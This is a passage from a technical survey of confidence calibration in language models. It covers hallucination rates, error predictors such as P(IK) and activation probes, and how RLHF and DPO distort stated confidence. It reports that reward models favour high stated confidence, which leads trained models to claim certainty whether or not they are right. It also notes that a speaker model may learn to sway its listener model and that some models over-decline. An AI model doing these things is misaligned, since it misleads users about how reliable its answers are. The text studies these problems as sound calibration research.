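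A model can know relatively little and still abstain often when it is unsure. Its accuracy depends mostly on how many facts it has learned, while its hallucination rate depends on how well it recognizes the questions it can't answer correctly and how much confidence it requires before answering. A developer can therefore change the hallucination rate without adding any knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon was 5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet it had the lowest hallucination rate of the leading models. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 8%. A small model can achieve such a low rate by declining most questions.

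Guessing more often can raise a model's accuracy, because some guesses are right. Fable 5.1 was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The extra correct answers and extra errors cancelled out, so the two models had the same overall score.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it is too cautious. Suppose the model with 60 correct and 20 wrong answers starts to decline 20 of the questions it used to get right. It still makes 20 errors, but its hallucination rate falls from 50% to 20 / 60, or 33%, because the newly declined questions are added to the denominator. Its overall score falls from 40 to 20. To find out how many correct answers a cautious model withholds, researchers have to make it guess after it declines, as Zong and colleagues did.

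## Can fine-tuning teach a model to predict its own errors?

Prompting can only draw on a model's existing ability to estimate its own accuracy. Developers can instead train a predictor of the model's errors. They usually collect the model's answers to many questions, grade each answer as right or wrong, and train the predictor to output the probability that an answer is correct. The predictor may be the model itself, a copy with some weights changed, or a small classifier that reads the model's activations.

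Most versions minimize the logarithmic loss on the grades. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the predictor minimizes its expected loss by reporting the true probability, at least on questions like those it trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model on the answers themselves, gives no such incentive and can make calibration worse. For example, *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that training on facts a model already knows tends to make it overconfident.

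### Predicting success from the question alone

P(True) judges an answer that already exists. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a prediction that the model makes before it answers. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 of them were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". For a prediction p, the average loss on these copies is

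−(2/3) · ln p − (1/3) · ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 2/3, so the model learns to predict the share of its answers that would be correct. The prediction comes from an added output head, a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the question into one number. Training adjusted both the head and the rest of the model.

"Knowing" here means only being likely to answer correctly. If asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picked an integer in that range at random would be right about three times in four, so its true P(IK) would be about 0.75 even if it did not understand what a composite number is.

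Kadavath and colleagues trained one predictor on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, short Python programs and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the missing last word of a passage. AUROC in the table measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model gets right more than half the time from the others.

| P(IK), 52 billion parameters | AUROC: TriviaQA only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier score: TriviaQA only | Brier score: four tasks |
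|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Only GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, was new to both predictors. AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752, so more varied training helped on an unfamiliar task. The largest gain, on LAMBADA, doesn't show transfer because LAMBADA was one of the four training tasks.

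Discrimination transferred better than calibration. The predictor trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, higher than on trivia. But its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, which dropped to 0.042 when the training included arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave almost every question a low P(IK), and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5. On GSM8K, the trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident, while the predictor trained on four tasks was overconfident.

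P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions came without any. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Hints for GSM8K problems also changed P(IK). Correct partial solutions raised it, solutions that led to a wrong answer raised it less, and solutions to a different problem lowered it.

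### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answer, as a percentage or a word. Supervised fine-tuning needs a target confidence for each example, but a single answer is only right or wrong, so they used GPT-3's accuracy on similar questions as the target. If it solved 30 of 100 subtraction problems with numbers of a certain length, all 100 examples had the target "30%". Some of these targets are clearly poor. An easy product such as 10 × 10 would get a low target because GPT-3 fails at most multiplications of two-digit numbers.

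The training set had about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction. One test set used multiplication and division. The other, called Multi-answer, had questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". The test questions differed from the training questions in difficulty as well as content. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 21% in training and 65% on Multi-answer, so a model that had only learned how often it was right in training would be far too cautious on Multi-answer.

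The table compares the fine-tuned model with three alternatives. The first is the model's answer probability before fine-tuning. The second is GPT-3 fine-tuned to label each answer true or false, with the probability of "True" as its confidence. The third is the single constant that best fits the training set. Calibration error here is ECE with an equal number of answers in each bin.

| Source of confidence (GPT-3) | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
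|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer probability, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On Multi-answer, stated confidence was much better than the alternatives, though still too low. Lin and colleagues conclude that it generalizes reasonably well to both sets, but the results for multiplication and division hardly support this, since its Brier score there was no better than the constant's and its calibration error was the highest of the four.

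They also tested whether GPT-3 had learned only surface signs of difficulty. A simple classifier that saw the number of digits, the operation and the number format had Brier scores of 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on multiplication and division. The fine-tuned model scored 0.290 and 0.127 in this comparison, though the paper's two results tables give different figures for it. Surface signs therefore don't fully explain the fine-tuned model's performance, but on Multi-answer the classifier's Brier score was almost as good.

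Putting 50 examples in the prompt produced nearly the same calibration as fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already represented something related to its accuracy, and that fine-tuning mostly taught it to report that information.

### How much of the model has to change?

If a model already contains information about its own errors, a small classifier might be enough to extract it. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested this on general knowledge questions with the base and chat versions of three open models, LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. They compared three designs for the predictor, all of which took the question and the model's answer as input.

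The simplest method was a probe, a small neural network that takes the activations of the model's last layer as input. The model stays frozen, so the probe can only use what these activations already contain.

The second design added low-rank adapters (LoRA), which change the activations at a modest cost. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

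W + B · A

Only B and A change during training. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, as in these experiments, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

The third design combined LoRA with a question about whether the answer was correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. Training adjusted the adapters so that the probability of "ii" predicted the grade. This is a trained version of P(True). In each design, the original model writes the answer, so the training can't make its answers worse.

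The training data were about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 existing datasets, with 2,000 held out for temperature scaling. To keep the adapted model close to the original, training included a penalty that grew as the two models' probabilities for the answer tokens diverged. The penalty mainly improved calibration. On average over the six models, it cut the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised the AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

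Kapoor and colleagues tested the predictors on MMLU in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. On multiple-choice questions, even the probe beat the untrained methods. On open-ended questions, good performance required adapters, and the version with a question did best. Agreement among ten samples, an untrained method, was fairly well calibrated on the open-ended questions but poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Stated confidence, also untrained, separated them about as well as the weaker trained predictors did, but it stayed poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

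Grading costs money, so the number of examples matters. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods and worked almost as well as using 20,000. Gains became smaller after about 5,000. The grades also contained errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers, and in a check on five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from those of human graders by 8.7 percentage points on average. Searching for the reference answer in the model's text gave a larger difference of 16.8 points.

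The predictors that used both adapters and a question also worked on material unlike their training data. They did about as well on social science as on other subjects, although the training set contained almost none. Predictors trained on multiple-choice questions transferred to open-ended ones and vice versa, and they gave unanswerable questions lower confidence than an untrained prompt did. On programming tasks, however, calibration was again less reliable than discrimination. LLaMA-2 7B's AUROC rose from 56.9% to 80.0%, but its ECE worsened from 41.0% to 46.4%. Only 3.2% of its programs were correct, so it was still very overconfident. Mistral 7B improved on both measures, with its ECE falling from 70.2% to 21.4%.

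In one study, 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B, which showed them an answer and a confidence for each question. They followed the model more often when the trained predictor gave a high confidence than when it gave a low one, and mostly ignored randomly generated confidences. But average accuracy improved little, and the participants who did worst on the exam benefited most. The researchers describe the study as preliminary.

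### Reading confidence from activations

Probes have since become more competitive. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, average each layer's activations over all the tokens of a model's answer. A random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, then uses one layer's averages and the answer's probability to predict whether the answer is correct. Other versions use all layers, compressing each layer's activations into a few numbers. The language model doesn't change, and the prediction takes less than a millisecond.

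They also propose a measure called EURO, because ECE gives a perfect score to a predictor that always reports the average accuracy. EURO assumes that someone trusts an answer when its confidence exceeds a threshold u. Trusting a correct answer earns 1 − u points and withholding a wrong one earns u points, which makes u the best threshold for a calibrated predictor. The score is the share of the possible points that the predictor earns:

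EURO(u) = ((1 − u) · correct answers trusted + u · wrong answers withheld) / ((1 − u) · correct answers + u · wrong answers)

In the earlier example of ten answers, five have a confidence of 0.9 (four correct) and five have 0.6 (two correct). With a threshold of 0.75, the user correctly trusts four answers and correctly withholds three, for a score of (0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 3) / (0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4) = 0.72. If a predictor gives all ten answers 0.6, the user withholds everything and the score is 0.67.

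The table shows EURO averaged over all thresholds, and a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins. The figures are averages over six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, writing calls to software tools, and summarizing scientific papers in about 25 words. The middle row uses only the answer's probability, corrected by a regression fitted to graded examples.

| Source of confidence | MMLU: EURO | MMLU: calibration error | Tool calls: EURO | Tool calls: calibration error | Summaries: EURO | Summaries: calibration error |
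|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Corrected answer probability | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| ACUTE, late layers | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

Correcting the answer probability removed most of the calibration error, but often by moving every probability close to the average accuracy. A predictor that used activations was much better at separating right tool calls from wrong ones. With Gemma 3 12B, using activations with 25 graded tool calls gave better results than correcting the answer probability with 1,000.

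Activations added almost nothing on summaries. A summary counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary, and that overlap may depend more on the reference than on anything the model could represent.

Frozen activations look better in these results than in those of Kapoor and colleagues, but the tests differ. Subramani and colleagues trained a predictor for each task and tested it on more examples of the same task, whereas Kapoor and colleagues trained on 16 datasets and tested on another. Frozen activations can support transfer between related tasks. Davidov and colleagues trained a probe to predict, during the reasoning, whether the final answer will be correct. They trained it on GSM8K and applied it unchanged to olympiad problems, where it did nearly as well as a probe trained on such problems. When they trained on olympiad problems and tested on GSM8K, the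 probe still beat the other methods. Both sets contain mathematics problems, so we can infer little from this about transfer to law or medicine.

### Deciding whether to attempt a question

A model that judges whether it can answer a question before trying can avoid a failed attempt. Yang and colleagues trained models to either solve a question or delegate it. Because this training could change which questions a model could solve, labels based on its original ability might no longer be accurate, so they sampled new solutions after training and compared the model's decisions with those.

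The table shows their results for Qwen3 with four billion parameters. Macro-F1 measures the quality of the decisions by averaging the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate". Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it chose that option with how often it chose that option when it should have. A model that always chooses to solve therefore can't score above 0.5. Ability is how well the model solves problems relative to the original model.

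| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Mathematics: macro-F1 | Mathematics: ability | Science: macro-F1 | Science: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| SFT on the decision only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| SFT with the model's own rationales | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| SFT with a stronger model's rationales | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

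Fine-tuning on the decision alone, without a rationale, destroyed most of the model's ability to solve problems. The model kept getting better at predicting which problems the original model could solve, even as it lost the ability to solve them itself. Adding rationales prevented most of this loss, and reinforcement learning avoided it completely.

Avoiding this damage explains only part of reinforcement learning's advantage. Yang and colleagues also tried supervised methods that protect the model's ability, such as LoRA, a penalty for drift, and mixing in ordinary problems. In mathematics, the best of these reached a macro-F1 of 0.75 with the same model, and a probe that left the model frozen reached 0.71. Reinforcement learning reached 0.85 in this set of runs. Its lead was smaller in science and disappeared for the largest Qwen model they tested, which has 14 billion parameters. On that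 model, reinforcement learning scored 0.57 and SFT with the model's own rationales scored 0.61.

The assessment used about 151 tokens per question. In mathematics, it achieved a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for sampling five full solutions and checking whether they agreed.

The learned decisions transferred to some new tasks. Training on mathematics raised macro-F1 on 722 Python problems from 0.36 to 0.64 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, and training on science raised it from 0.41 to 0.63 for the model with four billion. On competition problems outside the training data, the larger model attempted 91% of the easiest and 6% of the hardest. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker, and the larger model reached a macro-F1 of 0.51.

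### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A predictor can succeed without using any information specific to the model whose errors it predicts. Some questions are hard for almost every model, so a predictor that only recognizes hard questions can appear to have learned one model's limits. This may not matter for deciding which answers to withhold. But if question difficulty accounts for all of the predictor's success, any capable model can predict the errors, even those of a commercial model whose activations are secret. Access to a model's internals is more useful if they contain information about its errors that is unavailable from outside.

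Kadavath and colleagues looked for such information with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining data. They focused on TriviaQA questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Difficulty shared by both models can't explain why each had a higher average on the questions it got right, though the differences are small.

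A second experiment gave mixed results. When both models were trained to predict B's success, B did better than A, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. But both were equally good at predicting A's success, with an AUROC of 0.863.

Kapoor and colleagues found evidence against the idea that models use self-knowledge to predict their own errors. Mistral 7B predicted the errors of LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B did. General-purpose text embeddings also did about as well as a probe on the answering model's own activations. These embeddings come from a separate model and contain no information about how the answering model works.

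They also trained a predictor on the original grades but replaced every answer with a wrong one, so that only the question could help. This predictor did as well as the probe but much worse than one trained on the real answers. The best predictors therefore judge both how difficult a question is and whether the answer fits it. However, another model can also check the fit, and a more knowledgeable one may do it better.

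In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with larger models. When the predictor saw the answer, Qwen2.5 72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting the errors of both models, probably because it knew more of the answers. To remove this advantage, they hid the answer from the predictor. Llama then predicted its own success on MMLU with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. These accuracies are weak evidence on their own, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done as well.

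The stronger evidence comes from a single predictor, based on Qwen3 8B and trained on the graded answers of eight models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on only one model's answers. Much of what it learned about one model's errors therefore applied to the others. It also ranked answers well on a new dataset, but needed some graded examples from that dataset to become well calibrated.

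A test for self-knowledge should compare a model's own activations with those of an equally capable model, on questions where difficulty shared by both models doesn't predict success. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) designed such a test in *Masked by Consensus* for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and later added a model with 32 billion. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations on that question or another model's. Both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Over all questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

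They then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than another model's activations did. In mathematics they had no advantage, and on one set of questions the other model's activations were often better. This makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorized, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure. The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which also fits this explanation.

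The advantage is small, however, ranging from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA, averaged over layers. For Gemma 2, which had the largest advantage, Ashuach and colleagues' figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 on these questions, and about 0.56 at the best layer. The test also handicaps the outsider, because when the two models disagree, any sign that the outsider will answer correctly points to the wrong prediction. But this handicap exists only if activations contain model-specific information, which the test was meant to establish.

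Other work from 2026 suggests that difficulty accounts for most of the signal. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used the average failure rate of five other models on a question to predict whether a sixth would fail. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the sixth model's own activations. The probe may still be more practical because it needs no other models. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), the task was to write conclusions from given premises. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success on new material better than any probe that read the model's activations before it answered.

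Comparing two answers to the same question removes question difficulty as a factor. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies this test to a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe of its activations predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. A predictor that used the visible text did about as well across different questions, but the activations still carried some information about which of two attempts at the same question would succeed.

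Yang and colleagues also tested their trained models against another measure of difficulty, an estimate of how often OLMoE, an unrelated model, solved each of the 722 Python problems. A trained model's decision to solve or delegate had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success rate when OLMoE's was held constant, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's when its own was held constant. The decisions therefore reflected more than which problems are hard for OLMoE. But a single outside model is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since the problems that are hard for OLMoE may differ from those that are hard for most models. A comparison with several models of similar ability would be more convincing.

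## Does training on preferences harm calibration, and can it improve it?

Fine-tuning on graded answers rewards a model for reporting its true chance of being right. Most chat models are also trained on preferences, which gives them no such incentive. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes responses like it more probable. These preferences partly reflect correctness, but also helpfulness, style and tone.

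Two methods of training on preferences are common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, often using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

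### Overconfidence after RLHF

Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF-trained model by raising its temperature to 2.5. With two options, this turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.71 and 0.99 into 0.86. The same temperature worked on three tests, so the distortion was fairly regular. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

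In the best-known case, RLHF worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities (OpenAI, *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). A loss of knowledge probably did not cause this, because the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF.

Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison with the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, which outside researchers can access. The chat version's answer probabilities generally had a higher ECE and a smaller area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. The smaller area suggests that RLHF can also make confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which raising the temperature would not fix. Asking chat models to state their confidence, as described earlier, reversed some of this harm.

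### Why maximizing reward concentrates probability

Suppose a model can give two responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.9. It earns the most by always giving the first, however small the difference. RLHF usually prevents such a complete collapse with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the weight of this penalty, the best solution is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

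Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for response y, and R(y) is the reward. DPO is designed to reach the same solution without computing the reward separately.

A small β turns mild preferences into near certainty. Reward models usually treat the probability that a rater prefers A to B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If raters prefer A four times in five, the difference in reward is ln 4. A model that started with equal probability on A and B then ends with odds of 4^(1/β) to 1 in favor of A, which is 4 to 1 when β is 1, 16 to 1 when β is 0.5, and about a million to 1 when β is 0.1. Even when β is 1, the odds match how often raters prefer A, which may differ from the probability that A is correct.

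The formula also implies that a higher temperature can undo the damage if the reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of p₀. In that case, training raises every probability to the same power and then rescales them, exactly as a lower temperature does. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar pattern in earlier tests of gender bias, where models after RLHF scored much like an ordinary model at a lower temperature. But if the reward model gives its highest score to a fluent wrong answer, training can change how the answers rank by probability, and no temperature will restore the original ranking.

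### Which stage of training does the damage?

The chat version of Llama-2-70B had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so comparing it with the base model can't show which stage caused the harm. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The version with DPO added was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. This fits their theory, since pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimize a proper loss and DPO does not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a form of fine-tuning to repair such models, also found the worst calibration with DPO.

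Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found instead that supervised fine-tuning on instructions generally worsened LLaMA-7B's calibration, and that RLHF with PPO afterwards did no significant further harm. They measured the probabilities of the next token in ordinary text, of the first token of names in factual sentences, and of answer letters on MMLU.

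The paper's RLHF experiment may understate the harm because it used low-rank adapters instead of updating all the weights. In its supervised fine-tuning experiments, such adapters greatly limited the damage to calibration. The RLHF run also started from a model that supervised fine-tuning had already made overconfident.

Zhu and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration even though it uses a proper loss. Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, did the most harm. Conversations written by volunteers did less, and the researchers suggest this is because the conversations were more varied. Calibration usually got worse with more passes through the data. A proper loss favors calibration on text like the training data, and a small, uniform dataset can make a model confident in ways that aren't justified on other text.

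Post-training can also improve confidence estimates. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training. The post-trained versions had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC across model sizes with all three methods of measuring confidence. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show that preference training caused the improvement.

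### Reward models that favor high numbers

A model's stated confidence can also become inflated because the reward model scores it as part of the response. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) first compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, the models used a wide range of a 0-to-10 confidence scale before this training and gave mostly high scores after it.

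To find the cause, the researchers took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test for reward models that marks one response in each pair as better. They added an instruction to state confidence and attached random confidence scores to the responses, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two responses were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently favored the one with the high score, even for responses that RewardBench marked as worse. When the worse response had a high score and the better one a low score, the reward models favored the worse response much more often than they did without confidence scores.

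The numbers were random, so they contained no information about quality. But this test alone doesn't show that the bias affects training. Better evidence comes from two versions of Llama3-8B that Leng and colleagues trained by PPO with the same ordinary reward model. One version never had to state its confidence during training, while the other had to in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table shows their results without step-by-step reasoning, along with those of two fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C.

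| Llama3-8B, stated confidence | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: AUROC | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.093 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| PPO without confidence requests | 0.068 | 0.651 | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.096 | 0.505 | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| PPO-M | 0.027 | 0.612 | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.399 | 0.581 |
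| PPO-C | 0.032 | 0.589 | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.349 | 0.486 |

With confidence requests, the AUROC fell to 0.50–0.52, close to chance, on all six test sets. The reward model's bias had apparently led the model to state high confidence whether or not its answer was right.

PPO without confidence requests did less harm to calibration than Leng and colleagues suggest. For Llama3-8B, it lowered the ECE in nine of 12 comparisons across six test sets and two kinds of prompt, although they write that it worsened calibration. Higher accuracy probably explains much of the improvement. If a model always states a confidence near 100%, its ECE is about 1 minus its accuracy, so the ECE falls whenever accuracy rises. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered the ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 1 both before and after PPO, as expected if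 the model almost always states a confidence near 100%.

### Correcting the reward

PPO-M retrains the reward model. Each preferred response A and rejected response B appears once with a high confidence score and once with a low one, and the reward model minimizes

loss = −log σ(R(A, high) − R(A, low)) − log σ(R(B, low) − R(B, high))

The first term is small when the reward model scores A higher with high confidence than with low confidence, and the second is small when it scores B higher with low confidence than with high confidence. Ordinary PPO then uses the corrected reward model. The method relies on existing preferences, so it doesn't need answers graded as right or wrong.

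PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence from a response, gets a score q for the remaining text, and calculates

reward = q + 2 · (q − m) · (s − 0.5)

In this formula, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points to the reward if the response scores 1 point above the average, and subtracts 0.8 points if it scores 1 point below. A confidence of 0.5 leaves the reward unchanged.

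On GSM8K, PPO-M cut Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.44 percentage points. Accuracy was 2.73 points higher than with PPO on the same prompts using the ordinary reward model. General performance barely changed. On MT-Bench, which scores conversational responses out of 10, the model scored 8.05 with PPO-M, 7.87 with PPO-C and 8.00 with ordinary PPO.

The repairs improved calibration much more than discrimination. In the table, PPO-C has the lowest ECE on TruthfulQA, but its AUROC of 0.486 is slightly below chance. On SciQ, both repairs have a lower AUROC than PPO without confidence requests.

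The formulas may explain this. PPO-C's reward is linear in s, so a model earns the most by stating 1 whenever it expects an above-average score and 0 otherwise. Scoring confidence by its absolute difference from the outcome creates the same incentive to exaggerate. PPO-M requires only that high confidence score above low confidence on preferred responses, and doesn't specify what the confidence should be. Both methods also rely on judgments of quality instead of correctness, so a well-written wrong answer can still earn a reward for high confidence.

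Leng and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO. A model trained by DPO has an implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable a response has become since the start of training:

R(y) = β · log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Their method, CDPO, adds the two terms of PPO-M to the ordinary DPO loss with a weight w:

loss = −log σ(R(A) − R(B)) − w · [log σ(R(A, high) − R(A, low)) + log σ(R(B, low) − R(B, high))]

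The CDPO experiments started from a version of Mistral-7B that had already been trained with DPO. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, CDPO lowered the model's ECE from 0.418 to 0.189 and raised its AUROC from 0.525 to 0.718. Ordinary DPO on the same new data reached only 0.346 and 0.595, so most of the gain came from the terms CDPO adds. On SciQ with direct answers, CDPO worsened calibration, raising ECE from 0.085 to 0.097, although AUROC improved from 0.581 to 0.724. Preference training can therefore improve both calibration and discrimination if the pairs contrast levels of confidence.

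### Training a model for its listener

A response can convey confidence without a number, for example through an authoritative tone or added detail. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to sound convincing when right and doubtful when wrong. They created the preference data automatically, using known answers and a second model that acted as a listener.

They took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and had a speaker, Mistral-7B, write ten responses to each, with instructions to express its confidence. They used a follow-up prompt to extract the short answer from each response, compared it with the answer key, and then deleted it from the response. The listener, also Mistral-7B, read the remaining text and gave a probability of accepting the answer. They had to hide the answer because the listener otherwise tended to use its own knowledge, even when told to ignore it.

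A response counted as accepted if this probability exceeded the median of 0.66. The researchers then compared responses to the same question according to this ordering:

(correct, accepted) = (wrong, rejected) > (correct, rejected) > (wrong, accepted)

The ordering treats a convincing wrong answer as worse than an unconvincing right one. It produced about 14,000 preference pairs for DPO.

The main measure was AUROC, which shows how well the listener's probability separated right answers from wrong ones, on 1,000 new trivia questions. Averaged over three base models, LACIE raised the AUROC by 20.7 percentage points and lowered the calibration error by 7.8 points. The largest model, Llama3-70B, went from an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.80. As a control, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained models to prefer correct answers to wrong ones. LACIE's AUROC was on average 13.3 points higher than the control's,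 so the listener made a large difference.

The same listener model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so a speaker might have learned to influence that model without becoming clearer to people. In a small test of this possibility, five people accepted or rejected answers that Mistral-7B gave to 100 trivia questions before and after training. The analysis left out questions whose answers they already knew.

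| Human decisions | Before LACIE | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| All answers in the analysis | 79 | 78 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers but still accepted almost as many correct ones. This is encouraging, but the result comes from only five people and one 7-billion-parameter model, so it may not hold for other users and systems.

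Training also made models decline to answer more often, even though none of the training responses did so. Mistral-7B's abstention rate on the trivia questions rose from 0.8% to 25.3%. The original model had been much less accurate on the questions that the trained one declined, so abstention was selective. However, the trained model sometimes declined questions that the original had answered correctly, such as which number-one single came from a Diana Ross album.

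Some of the improvement carried over to TruthfulQA, which was not used in training. The share of truthful responses rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% for the control trained on correctness alone. The share of informative responses fell from 99% to 90%, partly because "I don't know" counts as truthful but not informative. The trained model could also be rude when it was confident, for example adding "Duh" to a correct answer about Pearl Harbor.

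LACIE gives a model little reason to express finer degrees of confidence. Suppose that the two best outcomes earn 1 point, the worst earns 0, and a correct but rejected answer earns a, which lies between 0 and 1. If an answer is correct with probability p, sounding convincing earns p on average, while sounding doubtful earns ap + (1 − p). Sounding convincing is better when

p > 1 / (2 − a)

This threshold always lies between 0.5 and 1. If a is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67, so the model has the same incentive to convince the listener at a probability of 0.7 as at 0.95.

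### Scoring what a reader concludes

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, also judged a text by its effect on the reader, but they scored the reader's probabilities instead of a decision to accept or reject. They call a model's text calibrated if it enables a reader to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a doctor who reads a clinical note might give one diagnosis a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4.

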